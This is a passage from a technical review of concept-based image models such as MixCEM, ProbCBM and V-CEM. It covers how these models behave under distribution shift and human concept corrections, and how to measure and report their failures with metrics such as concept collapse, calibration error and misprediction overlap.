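| CUB, full list | 98.0% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CUB, short list | 79.6% | 87.8% | 44.6% | 78.0% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| AwA2, full list | 99.5% | 100.0% | 44.8% | 64.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AwA2, short list | 69.6% | 75.6% | 35.5% | 42.1% | 83.7% | 76.4% |
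| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 90.9% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | 40.2% | 63.0% | 11.8% | 33.2% | 62.5% | 54.8% |

On clean images, MixCEM stays within about two points of the concept embedding model before corrections. On noisy images before corrections, no model in the table exceeds 36% on any task, and MixCEM has no consistent lead, doing slightly worse than the concept embedding model on both AwA2 tasks. MixCEM's advantage appears as people correct concepts. With the short bird list, correcting a fifth of the concept groups raises MixCEM to 27.7%, compared with 20.1% for IntCEM and 14.6% for the plain bottleneck.

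The scores near 100% on the full lists are less impressive than they look, because all images of a class in CUB and AwA2 have the same concept labels. A person who enters every concept has practically named the species. On the short lists, which are the more realistic test, MixCEM beats the estimate from concepts alone by about three points on CUB and seven on AwA2, so it still gets some useful information from noisy images.

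The table doesn't support the same conclusion for CelebA, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues draw it. Once all the concepts are corrected, ProbCBM uses only those concepts and gets 63.0%, so the best accuracy possible from the six concepts must be at least about that, and the estimate of 54.8% is too low. MixCEM's 62.5% is no higher than the concepts alone allow. On CIFAR-10, MixCEM stays below the estimate at every level of correction from 20% upwards, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to noisy concept labels.

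They also blurred, shrank, rotated and rescaled images, with similar results. In a harder test, they trained models on pictures of eleven handwritten digits, with labels for only five of them, and tested on photographed house numbers. The task was to decide whether the digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum. Performance was measured by area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. After all corrections, MixCEM scored about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model but only three points higher than ProbCBM.

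### When the extractor is confident and wrong

The gate can still pass an unfamiliar residual, because it depends only on how uncertain the network is about the concept. If the network assigns a 99% probability to the noisy zebra having no stripes, the gate passes 92% of the residual. After the correction, the label head receives 2 − 0.92 × 1.7, or about 0.44, which is only slightly better than the 0.3 it would receive without a gate. Adjusting the probabilities on validation images can reduce general overconfidence, but those images resemble the training data, so they can't be used to predict how confident the network will be after a shift.

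The test with birds on new backgrounds may be an example. A new background needn't make a wing's colour uncertain, so the gate can stay open while the residual carries information about the background. With the full concept list and no corrections, plain, hybrid and probabilistic bottleneck models all did better than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant embeddings, as in ProbCBM, block information unrelated to the concepts. With the short concept list, MixCEM did best.

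It isn't clear how much of MixCEM's success comes from the gate. Adjusting the probabilities helped on noisy images with both short lists, as one would expect if the gate matters. But corrections still worked well without the adjustment, and they worked less well when the third training term had a low weight. The study of five settings never removed the gate, so the third term may account for much of the success.

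Reasoning shortcuts are harder to handle because the extractor often assigns high confidence to wrong values even on familiar images, especially under the independence assumption. The gate then stays open, and both the image and the residual may look normal. MixCEM is trained with concept labels, which should prevent most such shortcuts, but none of its tests covers a system without labels.

Correcting a concept can make the output wrong when the extractor has learned a shortcut, even if no extra information passes around the concepts. An extractor that has learned the XOR swap labels a 0 beside a 1 as (1, 0). If a person corrects only the left digit, the concepts become (0, 0) and the output changes from 1, which was correct, to 0. Correcting the second digit as well changes the output back to 1. Someone who checks the output after each correction might conclude that the first one was a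 mistake.

### Other ways to make corrections work

A separate group, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), found the same weakness in concept embedding models. For their paper *V-CEM*, they mixed random noise into images and text from five data sets, then corrected wrong concepts. The corrections had very little effect on concept embedding models but did affect plain bottlenecks. Their own model, also called V-CEM, replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned average, as ProbCBM does. On clean CelebA images, in an easier version of the task, V-CEM matched the concept embedding model at 64.5%, while the better of two plain bottlenecks got 51.0%.

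This repair removes the image's influence on every corrected concept, whether or not the image is familiar, which can reduce accuracy. On clean AwA2 images with the short list, ProbCBM got 75.6% right after all corrections, compared with 98.5% for MixCEM, which keeps the residuals. V-CEM should have the same limitation when the list is incomplete. De Santis and colleagues tested only random noise and didn't compare V-CEM with MixCEM.

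Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the extra signal supplies what the concepts lack and a correction can still change the part that represents the concept. To encourage benign leakage, the training objective adds the task loss computed after every concept is corrected. A hybrid model trained this way, with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra unlabelled numbers, classified 73.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 47.6% for a plain bottleneck whose label head was trained on true concepts. The hybrid model also responded well to corrections.

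The hybrid model also used the concepts much as the plain model did. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched the plain model's, about as many as matched between two plain models trained from different random starts. Without the added loss, only two matched.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage may severely weaken corrections under distribution shift. The added loss probably won't solve this problem, because it corrects the concepts but leaves in place the extra signal from familiar training images, which the label head can keep relying on. MixCEM's third training term removes the residuals, which trains the label head to predict without them.

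No other group appears to have rerun MixCEM's tests on shifted images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) improves the accuracy of the concept probabilities, which MixCEM's gate depends on, and reports better calibration on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it adds its method to an ordinary concept embedding model, which has no gate.

Extra information can also reach the label head intact and go largely unused. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested a concept embedding model on pictures of robots with foot types absent from training. A simple classifier could read the foot's shape from the concept vectors, but the label head made little use of it.

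## How to measure and report these failures

A concept-based system can return the right output from wrong concepts, or the wrong output when only one concept is wrong. No single score covers both cases, so papers usually report several. Papers don't always define these scores the same way, and a different definition can reverse a conclusion.

### Scoring the output

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of outputs in which every part is right, while *per-part accuracy* is the share of parts that are right. If the shortest path across a map of 900 cells crosses 60 of them, a system that marks no cells as part of the path has a per-part accuracy of 93% but an exact-match accuracy of 0%.

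Exact match also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. In path planning, van Krieken and colleagues accept any path with the same total weight as the true shortest one, because a map can have several shortest paths. For the dashcam task BDD-OIA, they take the most probable value of each of the four driving actions and score the actions separately, which amounts to PMM, whereas the digit scores in the same table use PTM.

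Neither kind of output accuracy depends on the concepts, so a shortcut with perfect outputs gets a perfect score.

### Scoring the concepts

*Concept accuracy* is the share of concept values that are right. It is misleading for rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 5% of images, a system that never reports one is right 95% of the time. The F1 score avoids this:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The system that never reports a pedestrian has an F1 of 0. But a system that reports the concept every time scores about 0.10 if the concept is in 5% of images and 0.67 if it is in half of them, so a detector with an F1 of 0.6 can do worse than always reporting the concept.

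An average over concepts also hides which ones are wrong. *Measuring What Matters* compares corrections to a bottleneck model from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were mostly on one concept, whether a robot has knees, which the detector also couldn't recognise.

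When a system samples its concepts, the evaluator also has to choose how to reduce the samples to a single value. On MNIST-Half's unseen pairs, this choice alone changes the unconditional diffusion model's concept accuracy by 13 points.

*Concept collapse* measures whether a system merges values that it should keep apart. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of possible values and p is the number the system uses. The shortcuts on the two digit sets make good test cases.

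| Grounding | Values used | Collapse | Digits right, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, intended | 5 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Half, either shortcut | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 38.9% |
| Even-Odd, both shifts equal to 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% |

High collapse is a warning sign, but a system with low collapse can still be wrong, because it can use every value and assign all of them incorrectly. DeepProbLog came close to this when Bortolotti and colleagues trained it to check two equations with eight digits. Its collapse was 0.01, but it read 11% of the digits correctly, about the same as random guessing.

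The formula counts a value as used even if the system outputs it only once. One misreading among thousands of pictures would lower a Half shortcut's collapse score from 0.2 to 0. Counting only values that make up more than, say, 1% of predictions would make the score more stable.

### Scoring confidence

To calculate expected calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

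ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Bin b contains n_b of the n predictions. If a system is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 60 of them right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.3. Van Krieken and colleagues measure their diffusion models' confidence in a value as the share of 1,000 samples that contain it.

Marconato and colleagues want a system to be confident about the concepts that the data determine and unsure about the rest. An ECE pooled over all concepts can't test this. For example, a Half shortcut that assigns 38.9% confidence to every digit has a pooled ECE of zero on the unseen pairs, because it reads 38.9% of those digits correctly. But it is equally confident about 0s and 1s, which it always gets right, and 2s, 3s and 4s, which it always gets wrong. When calculated separately for each true digit, the gap between confidence and accuracy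 is 61 points for 0s and 1s and 39 points for 2s, 3s and 4s.

### Counting inputs with several wrong concepts

Concept errors can fall on a few inputs or on many. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, proposed the *misprediction-overlap* metric (MPO) to distinguish these cases. It is the share of inputs with at least m wrong concepts:

MPO(m) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[input i has at least m wrong concepts]

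One example is a task that requires both the shape and the size of an object, with each concept predicted correctly on 90% of images. If the errors never fall on the same image, 20% of images have one wrong concept, and a classifier that needs both can't exceed 80% accuracy. If the errors always coincide, the limit is 90%.

Adding up MPO(1), MPO(2) and so on gives the average number of wrong concepts per input. Concept accuracy therefore summarises the MPO curve in one number, while the curve also shows how the errors are spread across inputs.

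The value of m that matters depends on how the system computes its output. A rule that needs every concept to be correct can fail on any input counted in MPO(1). If the system uses prototypes that differ in at least seven concepts, its output stays correct with up to three errors, so MPO(4) is the one to check. On CUB, Kazhdan and colleagues extracted 112 concepts from a trained bird classifier, with an average F1 of 86.3%, and found that a quarter of the test images had at least four wrong concepts.

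Some wrong concepts matter more than others, so the metric can be limited to relevant concepts. In the same study, the true values of 32 concepts were enough to identify more than 96% of the birds.

*Measuring What Matters* includes a task where every concept is relevant. A Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are, and the system has one concept for each. If each concept is wrong independently with probability ε, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept is 1 − (1 − ε)^27. An error rate of 1.1% affects a quarter of the boards, and 2.5% affects half. Lowering the image resolution reduced each detector's accuracy by only a few points, but raised the share of boards with a wrong concept from a quarter to more than half.

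### Output accuracy by number of wrong concepts

MPO leaves out the output. Splitting output accuracy by the number of wrong concepts connects the two:

output accuracy = Σ_k P(k concepts wrong) · P(output right | k concepts wrong)

The next table applies this to the 84 unseen pairs of MNIST-Even-Odd for two shortcuts. One reads all the odd digits correctly but misreads the even ones. The other shifts odd and even digits by the same amount and misreads every digit.

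| Wrong digits in the pair | Odd digits correct: pairs | Odd digits correct: sums right | All digits wrong: pairs | All digits wrong: sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 84 | 34 |
| Total | 84 | 21 (25.0%) | 84 | 34 (40.5%) |

The system that misreads everything has the higher output accuracy, but the first row reverses the ranking. The other system gets 20% of the sums right by reading both digits correctly, while the system that misreads everything gets none right that way. All of its correct sums come from errors that cancel, and many of those outputs would probably be wrong if the program did something other than addition.

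The row for zero wrong concepts also tests the step from concepts to output. With a correct program and TMP or MMP, output accuracy in this row must be 100% if the concept scores use the same vector as the output. PTM can score lower because its output need not follow from the concepts the system reports.

When the label head is learned, its accuracy on true concept values tests both the head and the concept list. In *Measuring What Matters*, a classifier sorted robots into two types, and 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot that never appeared in training. Given the true value of every listed concept, the label head was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new feet, because the list had no entry for the new feet.

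For tasks with dozens of concepts, a few groups such as 0, 1–3 and 4 or more would be enough.

### How the same model can look good or bad

On Half's unseen pairs, the unconditional diffusion model scores 10.95% with PTM, which is worse than adding two random digits, and 44.11% with MMP, which is better than any of the simple baselines. If a paper reports only one rule, its conclusion about the model depends on which rule it chose, and it can't draw either conclusion without baselines.

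The number of pictures makes these scores look more precise than they are. Half's unseen test set has 1,080 pictures but only 18 ordered pairs, so each pair is worth 5.6 percentage points. The PTM score of 10.95% is close to two pairs out of 18, and DeepProbLog's 5.81% is close to one. The spread of 0.05 points around the PTM score shows that the ten training runs agree, but not how the score would change if the designers had left out different pairs. Reporting accuracy for each pair would be more useful than reporting the overall score more precisely.

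The number of training runs matters too. Van Krieken and colleagues trained each diffusion model ten times, but took their scores for DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and BEARS from the BEARS experiments, which used five runs each. If each DeepProbLog run on Half were equally likely to learn any of the three groundings, all five runs would miss the intended one 13% of the time, compared with 2% for ten runs. DeepProbLog's failure to find the intended grounding is therefore only weak evidence that its training favours shortcuts.

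Comparing five runs of one method with ten of another is still enough to detect a large difference. If every run of one method beats every run of the other, the one-sided Mann-Whitney test gives p = 1/3003. With three runs per method, as in the MixCEM scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

When two aggregation rules are applied to the same trained models, a paired test is appropriate because it compares them run by run. *Measuring What Matters* uses a paired t-test over ten runs for its comparisons. It reports standard errors, whereas Bortolotti and colleagues report standard deviations. With ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge how much the runs vary.

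### Errors in the published scores

Van Krieken and colleagues report bugs in the rsbench and BEARS code for both BDD-OIA metrics, and they recalculated the baseline scores. The ECE fell from 84% to 38.89% for DeepProbLog and from 58% to 16.00% for BEARS. Both sets of values come from the same training runs, so the difference must come from how the two groups computed the metric. BEARS is still better calibrated than DeepProbLog, but anyone who compares a new method with the old values will overestimate the improvement. It is unclear whether the bugs also affect the rsbench scores for the computer-generated traffic scenes, which use the same kind of averaged F1.

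The diffusion paper also has inconsistencies. It reports the same out-of-distribution ECE for both digit sets, and it gives two concept accuracies, 14.25% and 15.60%, for the conditional model on Even-Odd's unseen pairs. Drawing new samples could shift an average over roughly 100,000 digits by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but hardly by 1.35, so the two accuracies probably come from different evaluations or different versions of the model. The paper lists the BDD-OIA result under unconditional entropy, although its appendix describes training with the conditional version.

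Judging by the symbols, the list of settings swaps the descriptions of the weights on the concept loss and the output loss. The recommended values are 0.00001 and 1, so anyone who followed the descriptions to reproduce the work would get a very different model.

This makes small differences in the tables hard to trust, but it doesn't change the main finding about the voting rules, where the differences are much larger.

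### Birds with one attribute swapped

Testing concept recognition on its own requires inputs in which a concept changes while everything that usually accompanies it stays the same. Ordinary bird photographs don't provide this. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 bottleneck papers, 72 of which used the bird dataset CUB, where models usually train on one fixed list of attributes per species. A network can therefore recognise the species, output its list, and score almost perfectly on concepts without using the crown or wing in the image.

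In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built a test set to expose this. Its 38,400 generated images cover 768 combinations of a species and an attribute it doesn't normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Because an image generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for such a bird, the researchers generated two images from the same starting noise, one of the altered jay and one of a bird that naturally has the attribute, and linked the two processes in the early steps. A vision-language model then checked 500 candidates per combination, and the researchers kept the best 50. Human reviewers removed attributes and combinations that still looked wrong.

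For each image, Bader and colleagues checked whether a model reports the new attribute and whether it stops reporting the old one. The table also includes three trivial strategies for comparison.

| | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Concepts right, ordinary CUB test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "absent" | 0% | 100% | – |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall the species' usual list | 0% | 0% | 100% |
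| Bottleneck, trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | 0.39% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The two columns for altered birds are informative only when read together. The system with one network per concept scores perfectly on dropping the old attribute, but it apparently answers "absent" to nearly everything. A coin flip or any constant answer would average 50% across the two columns. The separately trained bottleneck averages 46%, the jointly trained one 44%, the concept embedding model 66% and people 95%.

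On ordinary photographs, the bottleneck models agree with the species lists more often than the human annotators do. This is possible because each list applies to every photograph of a species, regardless of what the photograph shows. When a list includes one of the attributes tested in both data sets, the annotators marked it in only 57.5% of that species' photographs. High concept accuracy on CUB can therefore come from recognizing the species rather than detecting its attributes in the photograph.

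These failures occurred because the species predicted the concept labels too well. They are not reasoning shortcuts of the kind found in digit addition, because the models had concept labels. Some of the drop may also come from the use of generated images, since the comparison includes no generated birds without a swap. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the designers used only species that a classifier trained on real photographs had recognised in all 20 trial images.

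SUB doesn't score outputs, and a blue jay with a yellow crown has no obvious correct species label. It tests only new combinations, so it complements tests with blur or changed rules but can't replace them.

### Choosing a rule before seeing the test

Researchers usually choose between models or rules using validation data that resemble the training data, which can select the wrong one for new combinations. On Half and Even-Odd, PTM beats MMP by 10 to 74 points on familiar pairs, but MMP does better on unseen pairs. Bader and colleagues found another reversal when they trained bottleneck models both separately and jointly with four kinds of concept label. Joint training gave higher concept accuracy on ordinary photographs in three of the four cases but was worse at detecting the new attribute in all four.

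Scores on familiar and shifted data can move in opposite directions when a model gains accuracy from a regularity that the shift breaks. In Half, the regularity is which digits appear together, and in CUB it is which attributes belong to a species. There is less reason to expect a reversal when the shift leaves the regularity intact. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study tested three bottleneck models on corrupted photographs. At the highest severity, the models kept their order on ImageNet, but on CUB the two that scored lowest on clean images swapped places. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

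The safest way to choose an aggregation rule is to decide in advance which errors matter. If only a completely correct output counts and the extractor's probabilities are trustworthy, PTM follows from that decision. If the extractor will encounter new combinations, that is a reason to try MMP, but researchers should state it before looking at the test scores.

Another option is to hold out some training combinations for validation. This works when there are many combinations, but the digit sets have too few. In Half, only 0 + 0 can be left out without removing a digit from training. In Even-Odd, four of the eight sums can be left out, but leaving out 4 + 6 raises the number of consistent readings of the even digits from 6 to 49. The validation task would then be much more ambiguous than the real one.

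Researchers can create shifts in appearance artificially. When Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable concepts, they used accuracy on corrupted training images to choose how many to keep, then reported results on separate test images. Removing concepts lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.6 points, so selecting by clean accuracy would have kept every concept. Their main results use the same ten types of corruption for selection and testing, which could overstate the method's benefit, but they got comparable results when they left one type out while measuring concept stability.

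Hyperparameter selection can also use information that training did not. Van Krieken and colleagues trained their digit models without concept labels, but searched for the entropy weight that best balanced accuracy and calibration. Measuring concept calibration requires concept labels, so the search apparently used them. They ran the search only for the conditional variant and reused the settings for the unconditional one, which may explain part of the difference between the two.

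If researchers have to use shifted data to make the choice, they can split those data by combination, use one part to choose, and report results on the other. Splitting by image would put the same combinations in both parts.

### Reporting checklist

- Rule: name the aggregation rule for the output, say how the concept scores were read off, and give the number of samples.
- Loss: state which errors count, and whether outputs need an exact match or earn credit for each part.
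- Baselines: include the best constant answer, random concepts and, where one can be worked out, a fixed shortcut.
- ID and OOD side by side: give both for the same trained models, with concept scores and output accuracy by number of wrong concepts.
- Kind of shift: say whether the combinations, the appearance or the program changed, and how many distinct combinations the test contains.
- Seeds and test: give the number of runs for every method, explain what the ± means, and use a paired test when comparing rules on the same models.
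- Selection data: list the data and labels used to choose the rule, the settings and the stopping point, and mark any choice made after seeing OOD results.
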